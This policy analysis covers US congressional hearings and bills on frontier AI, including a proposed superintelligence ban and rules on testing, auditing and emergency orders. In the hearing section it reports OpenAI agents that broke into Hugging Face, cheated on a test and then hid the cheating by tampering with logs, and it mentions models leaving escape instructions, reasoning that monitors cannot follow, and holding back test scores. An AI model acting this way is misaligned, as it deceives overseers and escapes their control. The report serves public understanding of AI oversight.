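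The July break-in led at first to requests rather than hearings. On 10 August, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) wrote to House Speaker Mike Johnson asking for immediate open hearings at which the heads of the largest AI companies would testify under oath. All 19 signers were Democrats, so they depended on the Republican majority to hold the hearings. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* that House Democrats also sent OpenAI a list of questions, including whether a model had left instructions to help the next one escape. Unlike a subpoena, a letter like that doesn't legally require anyone to testify or hand over documents.

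By early September no committee appeared to be preparing a hearing. A congressional staff member told Irwin that the requests had gone "into the August recess void" (*Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, 2026). Then Hawley, a subcommittee chair in the majority, opened an investigation of OpenAI, according to Common Dreams (*Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step*, 2026). He held a hearing less than three weeks later.

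### The "Rogue AI" hearing

Hawley's subcommittee is responsible for disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. According to the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026), the subcommittee's hearing on 30 September was about attacks by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Hawley invited Altman, who declined. OpenAI said the invitation had arrived only the Friday before.

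Painter, whose nonprofit METR tests AI models and had investigated the Hugging Face attack, told the senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a test of hacking skill. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the break-in. Painter also testified that the agents had found ways to cheat on the test and then spent days trying to conceal it, partly by interfering with logs (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Such concealment is a problem for any law that relies on companies to report incidents, because they can't report incidents they haven't noticed.

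Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research studies deception by AI models, wanted outside researchers to test models throughout development, with the same access as employees. He also wanted companies to preserve the reasoning that models write out in readable language, since monitors depend on it. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how soon AI systems might communicate in ways that people can't follow. Hobbhahn answered "minus 12 months" and cited an OpenAI model from the previous year that had reasoned partly in something other than English.

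Kokotajlo, who used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI, came closest to asking for a binding limit. He estimated a roughly 50% chance that companies will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use around half of their computing power for AI research and development. He suggested cutting that share to, for example, 10% and using the rest for safety research and serving customers. He said that the companies had agreed on the need to slow down but had not done so, and that the government should intervene.

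This would limit how a company uses its computers, whereas an ordinary compute cap limits the size of a training run. It would also cover internal research, which a rule about releases misses. The reduction would wear off, though. Cutting research's share of computing power from 50% to 10% divides the amount by five, but if a company's total computing power doubled every year, research would regain its original amount after about 2.3 years. Companies could also relabel capability research as safety research. Kokotajlo's other main request, for much more transparency, would help address that. LaCasse reported in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that his proposals included making companies disclose how they divide their computing power.

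The senators were more interested in China and in who should pay for damage. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," said Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, also worried that slowing down would put the United States at a disadvantage if China imposed no similar limits. Gallego doubted that China, which restricts the internet so heavily, would let AI agents operate unchecked. He was probably right, but his point only partly addresses Ernst's and Peters's concern, because China could control AI use at home and still race to build stronger models.

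Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said Congress could not rely on voluntary commitments. AI executives had signed one at the White House the day before, and Trump had called it "morally binding".

Hawley wanted companies to be liable for what their agents do, a position he summed up as "if you break it, you pay for it". Ohm, a law professor, suggested strict liability for deaths, serious injuries and damage to critical infrastructure, so that victims wouldn't have to prove the developer was careless. Liability gives a company a reason to be careful, but doesn't stop it from training or releasing anything. It is also weakest against the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more in damages than it owns.

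Hawley also rejected the antitrust exemption that AI companies have been lobbying for. Without it, competitors who agree to slow down together may be breaking antitrust law unless the government orders the slowdown.

The day before the hearing, Hawley had announced plans for his liability bill with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat. The witnesses could still influence its text, and Ohm suggested specific changes to the federal law against hacking.

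### What a hearing can achieve

Hearings create an official record, which now includes Painter's figures. Members who have little time to study AI also learn from them. In 2023 the senators mostly asked what rules to write, while by 2025 Nathaniel Moran was asking about the risks of automated AI research. Hearings don't fully explain that change, since the technology and the news coverage had also changed.

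Testimony is less useful for holding companies to a position, since witnesses are free to change their minds. Altman faced no legal penalty for turning against licensing. Company leaders can also decline an invitation to testify unless the committee subpoenas them. Five days after Altman's absence, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta answered questions at a New York City Council hearing, but none could say how large the risk was, according to *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026).

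The majority also chooses the subject of a hearing. On 1 December, after months of warnings about losing control of AI, a House subcommittee held a hearing on how AI is "improving American lives", a phrase from the title of the House Science Committee's *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2026).

Democrats will make these choices from 3 January, when they gain the power to issue subpoenas. Senate Democrats are debating how to move quickly on AI rules, and one senator has proposed a select committee on AI (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, 2026). Limits on frontier models will have to compete for attention. In *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (2026), Hendrix and Jackson keep a list of the investigations that lawmakers have promised, and every entry for 23 November is about the chipmaker Nvidia. If a committee does turn to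 frontier models, it could subpoena Altman and ask why he changed his mind about licensing.

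## How would the proposed US ban on superintelligence work?

Sanders and Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September, a week before Hawley's hearing. The bill goes further than any of the limits that witnesses discussed in those hearings. It would ban superintelligence, pause other advanced AI, and outlaw weaker systems that show certain warning signs of superintelligence. After the pause, companies would need permission from a new federal department to continue.

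The Senate bill is S. 5493. Sanders and Casar named no other sponsors in Congress when they announced it, and neither chamber has voted on it. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. The sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January.

### The definition of superintelligence

The ban covers systems that outperform humans in most cognitive domains or tasks, as well as systems that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

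The sponsors' earlier wording was broader. On 3 September Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. OpenAI released its Astra model the same day, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If Brockman was right, the definition in the sponsors' summary already covered a released product, since AGI by most definitions matches people at most intellectual work. The introduced text sets a higher bar by requiring a system to beat humans, not just equal them.

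A regulator would still have to decide which humans to use for comparison, since a model can beat the average adult at chemistry and lose to a chemist. The regulator would also need an official list of tasks, and the choice of tasks could decide the result. A model that beats humans at 10 of 20 tasks doesn't beat them at most of the tasks, but it would if someone added another programming task that it wins. The part about disempowering humanity is even harder to test, because no safe experiment could show directly that a model can do it. Testers would have to infer this from the model's lesser abilities, such as hacking, persuasion and copying itself to other computers.

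### Precursor characteristics

The bill partly avoids this problem by banning systems at an earlier stage. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as anything about a system that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six examples. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one of them.

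The ban's wording is broad. Deployment includes use inside a company, so the ban would cover research prototypes like the one involved in the Hugging Face break-in. "Possess" could apply to anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public), and "fund" could apply to investors.

The table sets five of the listed traits against what current AI systems have done.

| Trait | Evidence from current systems | What a regulator would have to measure |
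|---|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | Claude writes most of Anthropic's code | Speed of research with and without AI |
| Getting around restrictions to hack into computers | OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face | Success at break-ins on a sealed test network |
| "Uplift" in designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | The sponsors cite AI's role in creating new viruses | How much further people get with the model than without it |
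| Deceiving humans | OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating | How often a model misleads people, and whether anyone told it to |
| Modifying its own functions | Coding agents can rewrite the software they run on | What a model can change when it has access to its own code and parameters |

The sponsors have come close to saying that current models would be illegal. In a September press release, they said that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI." Reason, a libertarian magazine that dislikes the bill, concludes that it would outlaw the frontier labs' existing AI. That argument is hard to rebut, because it relies on the sponsors' own description and a model needs only one of the traits to fall under the ban.

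On a narrower reading, "automate" could mean doing the whole research process without people, which Kokotajlo gave roughly even odds of happening by the end of 2028. Current models would not meet that definition, but the ban could still cover them under "greatly accelerate". METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as models did between March 2024 and October 2025, and it attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. On those figures, AI alone raised the rate of improvement by more than 50%, though lawyers could dispute whether that counts as "greatly".

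Deception is an even looser category. Any fluent chatbot can deceive someone if a user asks it to play a liar, and a poker program deceives people whenever it bluffs. A court might dismiss the poker case because bluffing at cards could not lead to superintelligence, but it would have more trouble exempting the chatbot. Measuring how often a model misleads people when nobody has asked it to would make more sense. However, Roll Call describes the listed traits as capacities, which suggests a test of what a model can do rather than what it usually does. Such tests can show that a model has a capacity but can't rule it out, because a cleverer prompt might succeed where the testers failed.

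To measure weapons uplift, a regulator could run a controlled trial in which one group works on a harmless stand-in task with the model and another works on it with only the internet. Such a trial takes months, though, and developers often release several models a year.

The leading models on sale in late 2026 would probably fall under the ban if courts read it literally. Companies would have to withdraw them or remove the prohibited trait. In their summary, the sponsors give the new department the job of supervising "the removal of dangerous capabilities", so they seem to expect companies to modify some models as well as withdraw others. Companies already train models to refuse requests for help with weapons, but this doesn't remove the knowledge. Removing the ability to speed up AI research would be much harder, because that is largely the ability to write good code, which many customers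 pay for.

### The pause and the new department

Stan reports that the pause would begin at once and cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. This threshold is the same as the EU's and a tenth of California's. It is low by current standards, so the pause would also stop work on models well behind the frontier. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from July 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, calculated from its 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens of training data.

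Casar is still right that the proposed ban wouldn't stop all AI. Specialised scientific systems, such as the protein-structure program AlphaFold, need far less computation. But the precursor ban depends on what a system can do, not its size, so a small biology model could be illegal if it helped people design weapons.

The pause would end once the Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A company would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit a plan before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call. The plan would let officials object before the company had spent heavily on training, when it is easier to refuse. The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their existence, with advice from a board of experts, and would supervise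 the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the ban.

One objection is that a new department takes years to build. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010. The bureau opened a year later and issued its main mortgage rules in January 2013. On that schedule, the pause would last about two and a half years. It could last longer, because frontier AI is a harder subject than mortgages and fewer experts are willing to work for a government salary.

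A slow start by the regulator would leave the pause in place, whereas with most regulators it leaves the public unprotected. The sponsors would be unlikely to see a longer pause as a failure. Sanders compared the situation to a car speeding at a cliff, where the driver should brake and not merely slow down. The condition for ending the pause is a weaker part of the proposal, because it depends on full staffing, which agencies rarely have. A president who disliked AI could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, while one who liked it could fill them quickly and issue minimal rules.

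A separate House bill, introduced on 15 June, would also create an AI department, the Department of Advanced Technology and Artificial Intelligence. FastDemocracy's *HR 9323* (2026) shows that the bill went to the Oversight Committee that day and has not advanced since.

### Penalties

People who violate the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders and Casar compare these prison terms to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving a company or taking away its right to do business.

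Reason objects that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness generally means knowing about a serious risk and going ahead anyway. Developers often find out what a model can do only after training it, so an engineer who starts a large training run could face prison over a result that nobody wanted. But if the law punished only deliberate violations, every company could say that its model's abilities were a surprise. The recklessness standard would be much easier to defend if the list of precursors were more precise.

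The sponsors justify mandatory limits partly by citing the companies' own promises. Meta said in 2025 that it would "stop development" if its technology went beyond what it could operate safely, and OpenAI said it would "halt further development", as the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders notes in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. The bill would have the government decide whether a company has reached the danger point, a decision the promises leave to the company. Casar said that letting companies set limits by their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry."

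### Support and opposition

Some employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and that people should not gamble on it. ABC News reported that Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking personally, considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Neither man's employer has adopted these views.

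The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that shares the sponsors' worry about superintelligence, declined to endorse the ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, said that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously" but that "a more measured approach is necessary". He didn't specify in the statement which provisions he thinks go too far. Three weeks earlier, he had called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping, so the lack of such a deal may be part of why the group declined.

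The sponsors answer critics who say a pause is unwise without China by pointing to the bill's international provisions. The department would have to work with the State Department towards agreements banning superintelligence, and US policy would include export controls and coordination with allies. However, the American ban would not wait for any of this, and other countries could refuse to sign an agreement.

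The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, opposes the whole approach. Its president, Daniel Castro, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" because more capable systems could speed up medical research and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). Castro was responding to the announcement on 3 September, before the full text was out. His argument is strongest against the pause, which would delay general-purpose models that might help with research. It is much weaker against the ban on superintelligence, because the sponsors' case for that ban is that nobody could control such a system well enough to get those benefits.

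### Other federal proposals for a halt

The data centre moratorium that Sanders announced in March targets the supply of computing power. Its sponsors say it would allow time to write strong federal rules, according to Noor's *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. According to the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), the bill's findings quote the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training. They also quote a later call, backed by Hinton and Bengio, to prohibit superintelligence until there is strong public support and a scientific consensus that it is safe.

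Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill to Pause AI Data Center Construction* reports that the moratorium covers upgrades as well as new construction. Otherwise, companies could keep adding computing power by putting newer chips into old buildings. Even with a fixed stock of chips, training runs could grow for a while. A company that normally trains a model for three months could use four times the computation by running the same machines for a year, or it could divert capacity from its customers. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, called the moratorium approach "idiocy" in March, arguing that China would move faster.

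Other proposals would target recursive self-improvement. Ro Khanna announced a broad AI bill on 29 September that was to include a temporary ban on recursive AI, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026). In November, Casar said that a short, single-purpose "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement should be a priority in the new Congress and might even win Republican votes.

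As with Hickenlooper's idea, companies could still train larger models, but people would have to do more of the research between training runs. If METR's estimate is right, taking AI out of Anthropic's research would slow the company's improvement on well-specified tasks by a quarter to a half. To enforce the ban, inspectors would need access to the labs' internal work and would have to distinguish AI research from ordinary programming, even though labs use the same tools for both.

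When an interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the bill with Sanders. But Reason notes that this bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it. The skinny bill would therefore need its own definition.

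## What would the US testing and oversight bills require?

The Sanders–Casar bill would halt frontier development, but most other AI bills in Congress would let it continue under supervision. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reported that by mid-September there were dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow. The table compares eight proposals for testing or supervising frontier models.

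| Bill | Trigger | Tester | Power to stop a model | State law | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley, Blumenthal) | More than 10^26 operations | Energy Department | Only if the developer refuses to take part | Unaffected | At least $1 million a day | Introduced September 2025 |
| Great American AI Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | Revenue above $500 million | Private verifiers licensed by CAISI | None | Overridden for three years | Fines for avoiding an audit | Draft, June 2026 |
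| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | More than 10^26 operations, with extra duties for bigger companies | Private auditors and licensed verifiers | Emergency orders | July text overrides some rules; November text keeps stronger ones | July text: up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an order | Introduced 23 July; revised 19 November |
| Kill switch bill (Lieu, Moran) | Risky models | Unclear | Press accounts differ | Unclear | Unclear | Unveiled 23 July |
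| Senate draft (Thune, Cruz, Klobuchar) | Most advanced capabilities | In dispute | Government can block a release | Overridden | Undecided | Under negotiation in September |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | Frontier models | Government evaluators inside companies | Government can block a release or order an emergency halt | Stronger laws survive | Civil penalties; liability for harm | Discussion draft, December |
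| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Most advanced models | Independent verifiers | No release without approval | Stronger laws survive | Model stays off the market | Announced 3 December |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act (Whitesides, Harrigan) | AI that does AI research | CAISI | None | Unclear | Unclear | Introduced 2026 |

The SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the Senate draft are binding limits, because each would let an official keep a dangerous model off the market. The FRONTIER Act mostly sets disclosure and audit rules, but its emergency power makes it a binding limit too. The Great American AI Act draft and the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would only produce information. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill could stop a developer that refuses testing, but not a model that fails the tests. The kill switch bill could be a binding limit or only produce information, depending on which press account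 is right.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, would cover any system trained with more than 10^26 operations. It would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing programme. The department's laboratories maintain the country's nuclear weapons, so they have long experience of classified tests. A developer would have to hand over its model's code, parameters and training data on request, and could not deploy the model until it had complied. Developers that broke these rules would be fined at least $1 million a day.

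The bill sets no minimum test result for release, so a developer that had cooperated could release a model even if its results were terrible. The department would share its findings with the developer, but they would matter mainly to Congress. Within about a year, the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, and its options for handling superintelligence could include nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

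According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei urged Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risk before release, but did not endorse the bill itself. His proposal is close to the milder half of the bill's requirements.

### The Great American AI Act draft

The June draft covered much more than safety. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists workforce development, AI literacy, cybersecurity and international standards among the draft's subjects. The draft's frontier rules depended on CAISI, which it would have made permanent by writing it into law. *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes CAISI developing guidelines and standards for AI security, but these would be voluntary.

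The audit was the compulsory part. A large developer would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the government to check AI companies. The verifier would judge whether the developer was following its published safety framework and whether the framework was adequate, then report to CAISI, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

In exchange, states would have lost much of their power over AI developers for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the wording could override several state laws, including three that apply to frontier developers. One safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

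### The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July

The sponsors dropped most of the unrelated material and kept the frontier rules. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party. The bill, H.R. 9925, applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

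| Developer | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Any | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also register, publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an auditor every year |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

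An auditor would check whether a company follows its own framework, so a company could pass by following a weak one. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which should prevent the weakest ones. Only a verifier would judge whether the company's precautions are good enough, and only the largest companies would need one. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the bill, said the aim was to focus on "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

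The bill defines precautions as "good enough" if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The model would have to contribute to the incident by helping with a weapon, committing a serious crime, such as a cyberattack, without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

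Weighing risks against benefits allows surprisingly large risks. If a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and the only possible catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the benefits outweigh the risk as long as the probability of the catastrophe is below 5%. Few regulators would let an airline or a nuclear plant operate at that level of risk, and a company that expects even larger benefits from its model could argue for accepting a higher probability.

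A very large developer could also reject its verifier's recommendations. It would have 14 days to say how it plans to respond to each one, and the verifier would then have a week to say whether it considers the plan adequate. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, withholding records or misleading the government, but not for rejecting a recommendation. The department could write rules requiring some corrections.

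Every frontier developer would have to report incidents. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have counted as a loss of control, so OpenAI would have had to report it within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and another co-sponsor, said such incidents should not "stay behind closed doors". But the reports would be confidential. Congress and the president would get an anonymised summary once a year, starting by January 2028.

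### Emergency orders in the July bill

The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the FRONTIER Act "a visibility bill at heart" with "a big stick attached". The stick refers to the Secretary of Commerce's power to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Because the power covers development and internal use, the Secretary could have used it on OpenAI's unreleased prototype if anyone had noticed in time.

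The Secretary would start with a provisional order, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too urgent for that, the order can come first. It takes effect when the company receives it and lasts up to 45 days. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold one and decide. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times with a new finding each time. The company can challenge a final order in federal court in Washington, but it can't challenge a provisional order in court before the final order is issued unless it has a constitutional claim.

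Defying an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years. The order would also cover modified versions of the model and, unless the Secretary decided otherwise, later models trained largely on its outputs. Without that rule, a company could get around the order by training a near copy.

The bill would make this procedure the only legal way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials who wanted to repeat the June order against Anthropic on those grounds would have to give written reasons and hold a hearing if the company asked for one. That would provide the due process that is now missing, but it would also take away the improvised powers the government has used. The rule might not cover export controls justified on other grounds, such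 as keeping technology from a rival country.

### Preemption and the November revision

The July bill overrides fewer state rules than the June draft. States could no longer impose new duties on AI developers concerning transparency, outside audits or incident reports about catastrophic risks. They could still regulate how businesses and individuals use AI, protect children and apply general laws such as fraud laws. State attorneys general could request the federal reports and sue developers for breaking the federal rules.

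The July version restricts states more in one respect, because its preemption has no end date, while the June draft's would have lasted three years. The scope of that preemption is uncertain because the July version bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new" obligations without defining "new". California could therefore argue that its existing law survives.

Obernolte and Trahan had defended a single standard in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that AI risks do not stop at state borders and that a bipartisan law would outlast changes of government. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside auditing of AI, praised the "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" but still wanted further changes, according to Capitol Releases. The consumer group Public Knowledge was warmer, calling the FRONTIER Act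 "the best proposal (so far)", according to a headline from Trahan's office.

ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to the remaining preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. The second objection is slightly too strong, because the bill would create a confidential channel for any member of the public, including employees, to report serious incidents. But an employee who knew that a company had broken the rules without causing an incident, for example by misleading its auditor, would have no channel for reporting it.

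On 19 November Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act that no longer overrides stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues say it keeps the independent verifiers and a power to block dangerous models, but has no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not joined it, although Trahan says they are still talking. Dropping preemption probably made the bill harder for a Republican to support, since a uniform national standard was Obernolte's main argument for legislating.

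### The Senate draft, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

John Thune, the Republican majority leader, has been negotiating a Senate bill with Ted Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The bill would impose a duty of care, requiring companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. In other areas of law, courts enforce such duties mostly after someone has suffered harm. The bill would also let the government block the release of models it judges unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court.

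The negotiators had not agreed on how strong that power should be or who should run the tests. Stan reported that Klobuchar insisted developers must work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz described the subject more narrowly, as catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. A bill limited to those risks might not cover an incident like the Hugging Face break-in.

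Schiff announced the MONITOR Act, the licensing bill, on 3 December as part of an AI safety package, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would grant the approvals, and independent verifiers would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. If so, the main changes would be that Congress sets the rules and a later president could not drop them without Congress.

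The SAFE AI Act, a House draft, would place federal evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. In September, Schiff had praised the similar idea of placing independent monitors inside companies.

It would also be the first of these bills to regulate the speed of progress. CAISI could require companies to state and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or limits on what goes into development, such as computing power. It could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. These limits resemble what Kokotajlo asked for in the September hearing, but CAISI would set them and could change them without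 a new law.

A limit on capability growth is harder to enforce than one on computing power. Progress on benchmarks is uneven, and a company could keep a model's test scores low in one period and reveal its real ability in the next. Evaluators working inside the company might catch this, so enforcing the limit depends on them.

Developers would also be liable when their models take unintended actions that harm outsiders. Under this rule, Hugging Face would have had an obvious claim against OpenAI. In an announcement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, the sponsors also promised civil penalties and an emergency power covering models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The bill's Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, described it more modestly, as clear rules and "an outside set of eyes", and welcomed the room it leaves for Utah's own laws.

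### The kill switch and self-improvement bills

Press accounts disagree about what the Lieu–Moran bill would do. Baeza Garcia reports that it would give the government power to shut down or restrict models, while Solender reports that it would require developers to build in an off switch.

A built-in switch would leave the decision with whoever controls it, presumably the developer. Government authority without such a switch could fail if a model had already copied itself onto other computers. A good law would need both, and the bill may have both, with each reporter describing one.

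Whitesides and Harrigan's Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track automated AI research and would add transparency requirements. A co-lead quoted by Whitesides's office said the bill is meant to give NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, "the visibility it needs". Better measurements would help anyone who later wanted to limit capability growth or define recursive self-improvement for Casar's skinny bill.

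### A model that fails a bioweapons test

Suppose the president signs one of these bills on 1 March 2027. On 1 June, a developer with $600 million in annual revenue finishes training a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. The model fails a bioweapons test because it gives novices too much help. The company has not released the model but wants to.

Under the **Hawley–Blumenthal** bill, the Energy Department's programme would have to be running by 30 May, just before the test. The department could demand the model and repeat the test. The developer could release the model despite the result once it had handed over everything the department asked for. The department's advice to Congress would be due in February 2028.

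Under the June draft, a developer with revenue above $500 million would need a licensed verifier. The verifier would report any failure to CAISI, but the developer could still go ahead. The process could not begin until CAISI had licensed some verifiers.

Under the July FRONTIER Act, the revenue threshold for a very large developer is $5 billion over three years. A company that has never earned more than $600 million in a year would have at most $1.8 billion in revenue over that period, so it would not need a licensed verifier, though it would have needed one under the June draft.

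Whether the company counts as a large developer depends on whether it has spent $1 billion in three years. Training the model on Nvidia's H100 chips at 40% of peak speed would take about 210 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $420 million at $2 an hour. Salaries, experiments and earlier models probably bring the total to $1 billion, though a frugal company might have spent less. If the company has spent that much, its duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor would start on 1 March 2028, nine months after the failed test.

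The Secretary of Commerce could act much sooner, because the emergency power has no start date and would apply from the day of signing. A provisional order served on 10 June would expire on 25 July. If the company asked for a hearing on the last possible day, 20 June, the Secretary would have to decide by 20 July. A final order issued that day would run until 18 October, and the Secretary could then renew it.

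But the Secretary might not know about the test, because a failed test is not one of the incidents that a developer must report within 72 hours. A large developer would have to send quarterly summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, but the department could take until late August to set up the system for receiving them. The company could also argue that a model on its own servers presents no imminent danger, though its case would be weaker once it announced a release date.

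Under Trahan's November revision, the federal government could still block a model if it learned the model was dangerous, and a state with stronger rules could enforce them too.

Accounts of the Lieu–Moran bill differ on what would happen if a model failed a test. According to Baeza Garcia, the government could order the company to shut the model down or restrict it. Solender writes that the company would need a working off switch whether or not the model failed.

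Under the Senate draft, the government could block the release, and the company could sue. But the bill might not cover the company, because it is meant for models with the most advanced capabilities. Reuters named only Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as American companies that have such models, and a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations could be some way behind theirs by the middle of 2027.

Under the **SAFE AI Act**, the Secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately. The ordinary rules, which would put government testers inside the company and set standards the model must meet, would mostly start on 1 September 2028, 18 months after signing. From then on, the evaluators should discover the problem themselves, before the company's staff began using the model.

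Once licensing under the MONITOR Act had started, the regulator would presumably refuse to approve a flawed model until the developer had fixed it and a verifier had confirmed the fix. No official would have to prove an emergency. However, the company could still use the model internally, and someone could still steal it.

**Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act.** Nothing would happen, since the bill is about AI research and not about weapons.

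The developer could release the model without permission under the two bills that only produce information. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would also allow this once the developer had cooperated. If officials did nothing, the developer could release the model under the FRONTIER Act but not under the MONITOR Act.

### Criticisms and replies

#### CAISI and the shortage of testers

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, pointed out that the June draft relied on things that do not exist yet, including methods for evaluating models, ways of measuring recursive self-improvement and loss of control, and a supply of certified assessors. The institute wrote that the draft "compresses what will be a multi-year build into single sentences." The July bill is open to the same criticism because it gives the Commerce Department 180 days to write the rules for safety frameworks and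 verifiers.

Supporters can reply that private verifiers reduce the number of government testers needed. The department would still have to judge whether a verifier's methods are sound, which takes much of the same expertise, but it could do that with fewer people. A market for private verification may also develop before Congress acts. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. A shortage of skilled federal employees would affect the SAFE AI Act most, because the act relies on them to test frontier models.

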